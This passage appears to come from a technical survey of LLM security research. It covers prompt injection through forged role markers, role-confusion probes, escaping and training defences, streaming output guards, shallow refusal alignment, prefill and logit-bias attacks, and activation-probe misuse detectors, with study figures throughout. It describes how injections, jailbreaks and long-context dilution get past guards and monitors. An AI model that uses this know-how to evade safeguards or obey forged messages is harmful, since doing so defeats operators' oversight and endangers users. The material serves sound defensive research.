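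A tool result has a similar effect even without the defensive sentence, because training teaches models to use tool results as information. An attacker who places text there gains more by making it appear to come from outside the tool result. The tool test in *Nameless Tokenization* is consistent with this explanation. On Qwen 3.8 27B, removing the IDs from forged tool results cut attack success by 51.7 points with the bare system message and by 52.7 with the defensive one.

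The defensive sentence stopped nearly all the attacks by itself on Gemma 4 31B but none on gpt-oss-20b, where removing the IDs did not help either. The two studies also used different tasks, printing a harmless code and calling a harmful tool. Neither study varied the task alone, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the task.

The role the attacker imitates matters less. When Zhan and colleagues changed their forged system turn to a user turn, the gap changed by at most three points on Llama and Qwen3 8B, but it shrank by 25 points on GLM-4.5. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of complete tasks with several tool calls, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3 8B and 6.8 on Qwen3 32B, compared with 8.1 and 18.0 for direct harm in InjecAgent.

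All these drops occur when the attacker keeps using the official markers. Zhan and colleagues also tested an attacker who searched for other spellings that contain no reserved IDs. The best of these came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended attack on all four models. Removing the IDs is still worthwhile because it adds no overhead and stops the standard attack, but it guarantees only which tokens reach the model, not how the model responds to them.

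### Roles inferred from style

A model could identify the author of any text by finding the last reserved token that opened a message and reading the role name that follows it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can follow this rule. But ordinary training does not force a model to learn it. In normal conversations, short requests come from users and structured data comes from tools, so a model that judges the author by style will nearly always be right.

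In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much models rely on style. They put each passage of web text inside the markers for five roles in turn and trained activation probes to tell the roles apart. Since the words were the same for every role, a probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

They then applied the probes to real conversations and found that the style of the text affected the probes' output more than the markers around it. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user markers. Across four models, the probes gave user-written text inside tool markers a 76–88% probability of being user text.

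Style also changed what the models did. When Ye and colleagues added imitation reasoning to harmful requests, 61% succeeded. After another model reworded the imitation to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, 10% succeeded. Even if the rewording made the argument less persuasive, that seems unlikely to explain much of the drop, because absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%).

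In a separate test of 1,000 attacks on an agent, the researchers grouped the attacks by how strongly the probe classified the injected command as user text. The success rate rose from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. This result is a correlation, because the command was always the same but the text around it varied. The surrounding text that raised the probe's score could also have made the command more effective in some other way.

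### Tests on closed models

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues published tests of whether closed models treat a tool result as a message from the user. The tool results imitated the look of message markers and the style of a user's request, but contained no reserved tokens. A model might refuse some of the injected tasks no matter who asked, so the researchers also measured how often each model carried out the same tasks when the user asked for them directly. The table gives results for the office tasks in AgentDojo.

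| Model | Carried out from a tool result | Carried out for the user | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |

The share above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error. In a second test, the researchers drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same set of everyday jobs, such as handling calendars and e-mail. The attack succeeded at least 98.5% of the time on five models and 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

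These rates describe a favourable case for the attacker, who could insert any characters into the tool result, including some that AgentDojo normally escapes. Still, the results show that a model can obey forged messages even when the service keeps reserved tokens out of tool results.

The researchers also tested style and apparent structure separately. They asked models whether a snippet had come from a tool, in conversations where either the style or a set of imitation markers was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes because of style but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes because of style. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they do not reliably rank the models. But they suggest that Ye and colleagues' explanation, which stresses style, covers only part of the problem.

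Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.5 27B on misleading style and another on imitation markers, then tested both on examples absent from the training data. Training against one kind of imitation hardly helped with the other.

| Test | Original | Trained on style | Trained on markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
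| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch suggests why the transfer is so poor. After it was trained to resist misleading style, its attention moved from the words of a message to the nearest role label. But it did not distinguish a label after a real marker from one after an imitation, and nothing in the training data had required it to.

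### Role probes trained on random content

The serving software always has a record of which text came from a tool, so it can compare that record with the role indicated by the model's activations. Ye and colleagues suggested that such a comparison might detect attacks. Edelman and colleagues built a detector on this idea but changed the training data. They generated whole conversations in the correct format, filled the messages with random tokens, and trained a probe to separate tool messages from user and assistant messages. Random tokens have no style, so the probe has to rely on the conversation's structure.

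The detector scores every token in a tool result and flags the result if any token looks enough like something other than tool output. Because it uses the highest score instead of the average, an attacker cannot hide an injection by surrounding it with harmless text. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, the probes detected more than 99% of successful attacks with no false positives. They outperformed probes trained on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 probes modeled on those of Ye and colleagues.

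The probes produced no false positives on the clean test data, which contained about 2,150 conversations. Even if real traffic resembles that sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.14%, or 1,400 per million. The probes also cannot detect an injection that changes the model's behaviour without imitating another role, and the tests did not include attacks optimised against the probes.

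Asking the model where text came from is less reliable than using the probes. At first, both models correctly reported that the injected text did not come from a tool. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models to attribute everything to a tool, detection by asking fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma and to 25% on Qwen, while the probes still flagged every case.

### Escaping, training and separate embeddings

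A developer who cannot change the tokeniser or the model can still change the characters before sending them. The other defences in the table need access to the weights.

| Defence | What it changes | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping | Certain characters in untrusted text | The developer | Alters code and markup; misses some marker formats |
| Training for instruction priority | Weights | The model's maker, or anyone who can fine-tune the model | A training run; may not cover new kinds of imitation |
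| Separate embeddings | Input vectors and weights | The same | A training run; 1.0 to 11.4 points of accuracy in one comparison |

*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examines escaping in Handlebars, a template engine that Microsoft's Semantic Kernel uses by default for prompts. Handlebars' standard setting replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, including angle brackets, so it breaks every marker made from angle brackets. Markers made from square brackets, colons or Markdown headings pass through unchanged, and the developer gets no warning.

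Rashidi ran 5,760 trials on four older or smaller models. Escaping reduced the success rate of a task-changing injection from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The change on GPT-4.1 mini, from 96% to 94%, could be due to chance, and no attempt succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 with or without escaping. On GPT-4o mini, the success rate fell from 56% to 12% with one angle-bracket format but stayed at 100% with a colon format. For injections meant to extract a secret, escaping made no statistically significant difference on any model.

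All the markers in this experiment reached the models as ordinary text. Escaping may therefore help more where the tokeniser would turn markers into reserved tokens. Rashidi calls escaping free and harmless, but it rewrites the less-than signs in a programmer's code, so the model doesn't receive the code as it was typed.

Edelman and colleagues tested escaping on newer models. With AgentDojo's standard format for tool results, their attack no longer worked on Claude Opus 5, but on GPT-5.4 it still succeeded 86.6% as often as a real request from the user. When the results were in JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, the attack succeeded 83.6% as often as a real request on Opus 5 and 82.6% as often on GPT-5.4. A developer who changes a tool's output format may therefore change its security without noticing.

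Training addresses how the model uses the markers. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritize system instructions over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool result. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels, trains the model to obey only the instructions, and deletes marker strings from the data. Its successor, SecAlign, uses preference training. StruQ's deletion has the same drawback as stripping in the earlier test, because the model cannot answer questions about markers it never receives.

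An instruction hierarchy can also help an attacker. If a model gives users priority over tools, a forged message that it accepts as the user's gains that priority. Ye and colleagues add that a model can learn to recognise familiar attacks without learning who wrote the text. It may then distrust legitimate requests that resemble an attack, such as a user's own request to upload a file. The poor transfer between style and markers in Qwen3.5 27B supports their concern, though that test covered one model and one narrow task.

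Separate embeddings give the model a signal about the role at every token, so it does not have to look back for a marker. In the simplest design, the software adds a learned vector for the role:

input vector = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

With instructional segment embedding (ISE), the word "delete" enters the model as one vector in a user's message and a different vector in a web page, although its token ID is the same. The text of the web page cannot change this, because the software assigns the role. ASIDE, a later method, also separates instructions from data in the model's embeddings.

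*Nameless Tokenization* compares the two methods on models with the same base and the same instruction tuning. The table gives results with standard tokenisation.

| Measure | No separation | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Bare instruction succeeds | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Misspelt markers succeed | 74.0% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Forged user turn succeeds | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
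| Forged system turn succeeds | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped nearly all the attacks but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. ISE lowered accuracy by only one point, but it let some attacks through and made the bare instruction succeed more often. The researchers conclude that nameless tokenisation adds nothing to a model trained this way. That is true of ASIDE, but adding nameless tokenisation to ISE reduced forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% and increased forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%. An operator who combines nameless tokenisation with this kind of training therefore has to retest each kind of forgery.

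ASIDE achieved the strongest result of any defence against role forgery in these studies, but that result comes from one model and from attacks that were not designed to defeat it. ASIDE also requires a specially trained model, whereas a provider can add nameless tokenisation to an existing model by changing only the serving software.

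## Checking the reply as it is generated

Even when a model attributes every message to its real author, it may write something it should not, so operators also check the reply. The software uses the model's probabilities to choose each token and converts the tokens into text, which most chat services send to the user in pieces while the model is still writing.

Each conversion can defeat a check designed for finished text. The caller may control settings that affect which token the software picks. A token may hold only part of a character, such as two of the four bytes in an emoji, so a text filter has no valid character to read until the next token arrives. In their tests for *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) skipped any partial reply that was not valid UTF-8. Once text has been sent and the user has read it, no safeguard can take it back.

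### Judging a sentence before it ends

Suppose a home-safety assistant must never tell people to disable a smoke alarm. Its reply begins "Take the battery out of the smoke alarm", which could continue "and put in a new one" or "and leave it out while you cook". A filter that blocks the reply at "alarm" may stop good advice. If it waits, the user may read the first half of bad advice. Even a better filter cannot remove this uncertainty, because the model has not yet generated the remaining words. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common faults of streaming guards to these missing words: blocking harmless text on sensitive subjects and becoming weaker against jailbreaks.

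An operator can run the guard after every token, after every sentence or once at the end. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to work sentence by sentence. A buffer holds each new sentence until the guard has checked the reply up to that point. The paper compares this guard with others on WildGuardTest, a public test set. A harmless reply counts as a false positive if the guard flags it at any point, so every extra check is another chance for a false positive.

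| Guard | Designed to check | Harmful replies caught within two sentences | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentences | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Tokens | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Whole replies | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| WildGuard | Whole replies | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whole replies | 63.0% | 14.8% |

Guards designed for whole replies can do much worse on partial ones. On a test set that Yu and colleagues built, which includes the model's reasoning, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59.4% of the harmless replies at some point and Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 45.4%. That set favours SentGuard, whose training data came from the same process. But training on partial replies also helped on WildGuardTest, raising the share of harmful replies caught within two sentences from 61.3% to 88.7%.

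Kavumba and colleagues instead trained a guard to forecast where a reply is going:

score of a partial reply = average harm score of its likely completions

To estimate this for the training data, they had four models write four continuations each and scored the results with another guard. For example, if 12 of the 16 continuations of "Take the battery out of the smoke alarm" left the battery out and scored 1, and the other four scored 0, the target for that text would be the average, 0.75.

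On 813 harmful replies, the largest version of this guard stepped in by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5% and never in 4.9%. The figures for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where the text has already become harmful, were 89.9%, 2.2% and 7.9%. Both guards flagged about 4.5% of harmless replies in a separate test. Even when a guard stepped in by the end of the first harmful sentence, the user could have read nearly all of that sentence. The forecast also depends on what models usually write, so a harmful reply that begins like many harmless ones should score low until the difference appears.

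### What buffering costs

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying, in 16 chunks, replies that averaged 160 tokens. Their guard took 36 milliseconds per check. The last column of the table is calculated from these averages for a model that writes 20 tokens a second.

| Method | Checks | Delay added to the whole reply | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply, then check it | 1 | 36 ms | About 8 seconds |
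| Pause the model after each chunk | 16 | 576 ms | About 0.5 seconds |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 16 | 36 ms | About 0.5 seconds |

The third method hides nearly all the checking time as long as a chunk takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 31 milliseconds to write, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. A busy service or a larger guard could add much more delay. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns developers that some replies pause midway for several seconds while classifiers for cyber and biological misuse review the output.

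A service can also return a verdict without acting on it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes two moderation modes, "score" and "block". In "score" mode, the model generates its reply as usual, and OpenAI tells developers to review the results before showing the text or acting on it. If an application displays the text before this review, it can no longer use the scores to keep the user from seeing it.

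Streaming also causes the packet-length leak described earlier. OpenAI now adds random characters to streamed data by default to hide the lengths, though developers can turn the padding off to save bandwidth.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Safety training should make a filter's job easier by stopping most harmful replies before they start. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it did little more than that. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the base models they came from. At each position in a harmful reply, they measured

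divergence = sum over tokens v of P_trained(v) × log(P_trained(v) / P_base(v))

Both probabilities depend on the request and the harmful text so far. A divergence of zero means safety training has changed nothing at that position. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

In a second experiment, the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than to begin with a stock refusal.

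A caller who can write the first word of a model's reply can make a harmful answer much more likely. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" one time in 1,000, and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time when it does. The probability of a harmful answer that starts with "Sure" is then 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%. If the caller writes "Sure" for the model, the probability rises to 90%.

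Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful reply. People who write example replies do not normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises the model's own replies, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalised.

Qi and colleagues proposed training models on "safety recovery" examples, in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. Using 256 harmful requests, they trained the model to refuse from the start half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful reply the other half. They mixed in ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat on the same set of harmful requests.

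| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker supplies a harmful opening | 42.1–57.0% | 2.8–4.5% |
| Software optimises text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| The attacker changes the sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retrained model's answers to ordinary requests beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining. That measure is weak evidence of whether the model started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, which was the main drawback of the safety training Li and colleagues tested. The retrained model was also still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples. To counter that attack, the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens of a reply, which cut the attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 88.9% to 4.6%. A provider can impose this limit in its fine-tuning service, but someone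 who has the weights can leave it out.

### What newer work adds

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, but recent research still treats the problem as current. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces it to how models generate text. Each token continues the text so far, so a reply that has started to comply tends to keep complying. The paper argues that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening of the reply, and that training should teach models that recognise harm at any point to return to safe behaviour and stay there.

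Safety training can also affect tokens further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much it lowers the log probability of each token in a harmful reply. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with the new one. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline makes a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely, and the new method about 8,100 times. The paper also reports better resistance to supplied openings. Even the baseline had some effect this far into the reply, so "a few tokens deep" describes where the effect is concentrated, not a sharp limit.

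*ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that the effect is concentrated but moves it to a more useful place, an assessment of the conversation and a decision that the model writes before replying. The decision controls the reply. The difference between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The paper claims that this removes the single point of attack. That claim seems too strong if a caller can write the start of the output, because the caller might also be able to supply a favourable assessment.

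*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a role marker as a defence. Partway through a reply, the serving software inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant message. The activations at those tokens separate harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation becomes clearer as the reply gets longer. A simple activation probe can use this separation to stop a harmful reply. The finding suggests that a model's internal state can clearly indicate harm even while the model keeps writing harmful text.

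### When the caller controls the decoding

Request filters and refusal-based safety training both rely on the model being able to begin its reply in any way. Several common interface features restrict how the reply can begin without changing the user's question.

The most direct method is prefill, which lets a caller write the start of the reply, where a refusal would usually appear. Prefill also has harmless uses. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends it for keeping to a format, skipping introductions and staying in character.

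Other interfaces let the caller adjust logits. In the first section's example, "4", "5" and "four" had logits of 8, 3 and 2. If the caller adds 6 to the logit for "5", its probability rises from 0.7% to about 73%. The request is still "What is 2 + 2?", so a filter that checks its text cannot detect the change. The caller can use the same control to make the opening words of a refusal less likely.

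A forced output format limits what the model can say, because the software can exclude every candidate token that would break the format. Suppose an application sends a photograph of a mushroom, asks whether it is safe to eat, and accepts only "yes" or "no". The model then cannot answer that it can't tell from a photograph. It also cannot refuse if the format has no place for a refusal. Forcing a tool call can have a similar effect. The format description can also contain text, which a filter misses if it checks only the messages.

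Sampling settings and repeated requests give the caller less control but can still produce unusual replies. If each reply has probability p of being unsafe, and the replies are independent, the probability of at least one unsafe reply in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of failure, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one failure. A test that samples one reply per request therefore understates the risk from a caller who keeps trying.

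### Which controls remain

According to the 2026 documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, some of these controls have been removed and others are now standard. The table draws on Anthropic's *Create a Message* and the OpenAI reference page. "Not listed" means the provider's reference has no such setting.

| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the reply | Some models; others return an error | Not listed |
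| Change the probability of chosen tokens | Not listed | Listed; support varies by model |
| Receive the probabilities of leading tokens | Not listed | Up to 20 per position; support varies by model |
| Require output that fits a JSON schema | Yes | Yes |
| Require a tool call | Yes | Yes |
| Stop at a chosen string | Yes | Up to four strings; not on o3 or o4-mini |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefill, where the caller writes the start of the reply, but the Claude 4.6 models reject it. Anthropic makes one exception, for when a model refuses partway through a reply. The service may then issue a code that lets the caller continue the unfinished text on another model. The caller has to use the code within five minutes, from the same organisation and workspace, with the same request and the partial text that the service already sent. A mismatch normally causes an error. Callers can therefore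 continue a partial reply under the rule that a model wrote its start.

OpenAI's reference page still lists settings for returning and adjusting token probabilities, but warns that support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support returning probabilities. The same user could not tell whether some newer models obeyed the sampling settings or silently ignored them. The reference page describes the interface as a whole, so anyone assessing a service should test each setting on the model in use.

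Format controls are now standard in both the Anthropic and OpenAI interfaces. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON that matches the caller's schema, and OpenAI also accepts a custom grammar for tool input. OpenAI's message format has a separate field for refusals, so an application can check for one outside its own format. On a downloaded model, the user controls the decoding software, so none of these restrictions apply.

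### Judging the reply together with its request

A check on the reply covers whatever the model wrote, even if the caller changed the settings. But it may lack the information needed to interpret the words. For example, the reply "Yes, the second one" could be harmless or dangerous, depending on the question.

| Check | Text it receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | The request | The harm may become clear only in the reply |
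| Output only | The reply | The meaning may depend on the request |
| Exchange | Both together | The guard may still fail to understand them |

An operator can run separate classifiers on the input and output, but neither receives the complete exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found two general ways to get past the pair used in Anthropic's earlier system. Some attackers split a request into parts that each looked harmless. Others got the model to disguise its reply, sometimes so that it made sense only when read with the request.

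These methods also made the model less capable. The researchers tested two of them with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive a poor answer. But the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find another that reduces accuracy less.

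Anthropic's exchange classifier evaluates the request alone before the reply begins. It can reuse that processing each time it checks a new batch of reply tokens, which keeps the compute needed for repeated checks manageable. The researchers used the classifier they had trained on requests and gave it the reply as well, without training it specially for this task.

They then paid people to attack both systems and try to find one method that worked on eight harmful questions. They counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations.

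| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Time to find such a method, as reported by attackers | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Compute for the classifiers | Baseline | About 50% more |

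The exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per query, although two is a small number to base a rate on. The protected models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work at Anthropic found that the classifiers largely determine how well the whole system resists attack. But models may differ in which requests they refuse and how well they follow disguised instructions, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those differences from the effect of changing the classifier.

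Some of the improvement may also come from the exchange classifier's larger model rather than from reading the request and reply together. The older system checked the reply with a small model, while the exchange classifier used a larger one based on Claude Haiku 3.5. A fairer comparison would give an output-only classifier the same model and compute, and test both systems on the same protected model. Anthropic later reduced compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to its more compute-intensive classifier.

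## Detecting misuse from internal activations

An exchange classifier has to process the whole conversation again, although the protected model has already computed activations for every token in it. An activation probe uses those activations instead. It has no tokeniser or context window of its own, so it cannot split the text differently from the protected model or reach a context limit before the protected model does.

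### From activations to a probability

A linear probe treats each number in an activation vector as a piece of evidence for or against harm. With activations h₁ to h_d, learned weights w₁ to w_d and a constant b, its score is

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The score z stands for the logarithm of the odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)). Solving for the probability p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a vector has only three numbers (2, −1 and 0.5), the weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −2, and b is −1. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, and the probability of harm is about 62%. Training adjusts the weights and b until z tends to be above zero for harmful examples and below zero for harmless ones. The role probes described earlier use much the same arithmetic, with roles as the labels.

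Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from every layer of the protected model into one vector, so their probe can use evidence from any layer. The probe produces a new score at each token, which lets the service stop a reply partway through.

### Averaging away a one-token spike

If a single flag stops the reply, one harmless word with an unusually high score is enough to block a good answer. Anthropic's researchers therefore average the scores over a window of M neighbouring tokens during training:

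average_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

In the following example, every token scores −4 except the fifth, which scores 6. The window is four tokens long, and the probe flags anything above 50%.

| Token | Score | Probability from this token alone | Average of the last four | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.8% | −1.5 | 18.2% |
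| 8 | −4 | 1.8% | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| 9 | −4 | 1.8% | −4 | 1.8% |

Averaging keeps the probability well below the threshold, whereas without it the probe would have flagged the fifth token. If the passage were harmful and the scores stayed at 6, the average would rise to 1 at the second harmful token and the probe would flag it there.

A longer window smooths out spikes more thoroughly but reacts more slowly. With a 16-token window and the same scores, the spike raises the average only to about −3.4, but a harmful passage must run for seven tokens before it triggers a flag. The researchers found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best, and that much shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

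In deployment, they replace the window with a running average:

running_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × running_(t−1)

The software then only needs to store one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 scores. The constant α sets how quickly old scores fade. An α of about 0.12 smooths roughly as much as a 16-token window, and the spike in the example would raise the running average to −2.8. With an α of 0.5, the same spike would raise it to 1, and the probe would flag the harmless word.

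### Labels for whole exchanges

The training labels apply to a whole exchange and do not show which tokens contain the harm. Two replies can begin "Take the battery out of the smoke alarm" before one gives good advice and the other bad. An ordinary loss function would push the probe's estimate of harm towards 50% on the shared opening, since half of the examples that begin this way are labelled harmful.

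Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how harmful the probe already considers it:

weight_t = exp(average_t / τ) / sum over s of exp(average_s / τ)

loss = sum over t of weight_t × cross-entropy(label, p_t)

Cross-entropy is −log p for a harmful label and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it is large when the probe assigns a high probability to the wrong label. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

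Suppose a harmful exchange has just two positions, an opening with an average score of −3 and a dangerous instruction with an average score of 3. The cross-entropy is 3.05 at the opening and 0.05 at the instruction. An unweighted mean would give a loss of 1.55, and training would push up the opening's score. The weighted loss is only 0.06, because the instruction gets about 400 times the weight of the opening. The probe can therefore give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

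If the same two scores came from a harmless exchange, the weighted loss would be 3.04, because nearly all the weight would fall on the confident mistake. This weighting suits a service where one false flag blocks everything that follows. In the researchers' tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and combining them reduced it most.

### Anthropic's tests on recorded jailbreaks

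The researchers trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these attackers had contributed to the training data. The researchers again set the threshold to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations.

When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. It did better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers consistently let more attacks through. Different layers may represent different signs of harm, and with an all-layer probe the developer doesn't have to guess which layer is best.

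The 1.4% applies only to static attacks, which were written before this probe existed. It may also be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, even if the user had already read most of the answer.

The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did. Developers can miss this if they set the threshold on general conversations, since few of those are about chemistry or biology. A research laboratory's requests could therefore be refused far more often than the overall rate of 0.1%.

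The probe's main advantage is its cost. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models, taking the 27-billion-parameter version to have 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, two for each parameter, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The probe adds so little computation only because the protected model has to compute the activations anyway. An operator can therefore use the probe to check every token of every reply.

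### How a long input hides a short attack

Anthropic's researchers cut their test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested much longer ones in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes checked only the input, using activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In the long harmful prompts, they placed the request before, after or between large collections of code. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

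The simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole input and missed 99.13% of these attacks. To see why, suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 6 per token and everything around it scores −2. In a 200-token prompt, the average is

(100 × 6 + 100 × (−2)) / 200 = 2

and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same passage leaves the average at −1.999, almost exactly what it would be without the attack.

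An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it can still miss harmful tokens in a long prompt. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens receive 99.9% of the weight in a prompt with 100 ordinary tokens, but only 10% in a prompt with 900,000.

Taking a maximum avoids this, because harmless text cannot lower the highest score. The researchers' MultiMax probe has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one finds:

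score = sum over heads k of max over tokens j of (v_k · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation vector at token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and v_k holds the weights of head k. However, a longer input also gives harmless tokens more chances to produce a high score. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise: taking a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and using the highest of these averages.

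The table shows how some of the designs performed. In the last column, another model had rewritten short attacks as stories.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
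| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| MultiMax, trained with maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the ten-token design for further tests. It is similar to Anthropic's probe, which also averages over neighbouring tokens and flags a reply if the average exceeds a threshold at any point. The running average in the table flagged many more harmless prompts, but it used an α of 0.5, which smooths very little. It also used a linear probe on one layer, so the result does not show how Anthropic's all-layer probe would handle those prompts.

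Training on long inputs also worked but required 22 times the computing resources, because the stored activations did not fit in the processors' fast memory. The ten-token probe came close to the same accuracy on long inputs after training only on short ones. An automated search through about 2,500 designs supports using maxima, since both designs the researchers selected from it resembled MultiMax.

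None of this solved the problem of deliberate evasion. The two probes that missed the fewest rewritten attacks also flagged 70% and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so they caught more attacks partly because they flagged more conversations overall. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, although Google has deployed probes based on this work for Gemini.

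### What the model's own computation adds

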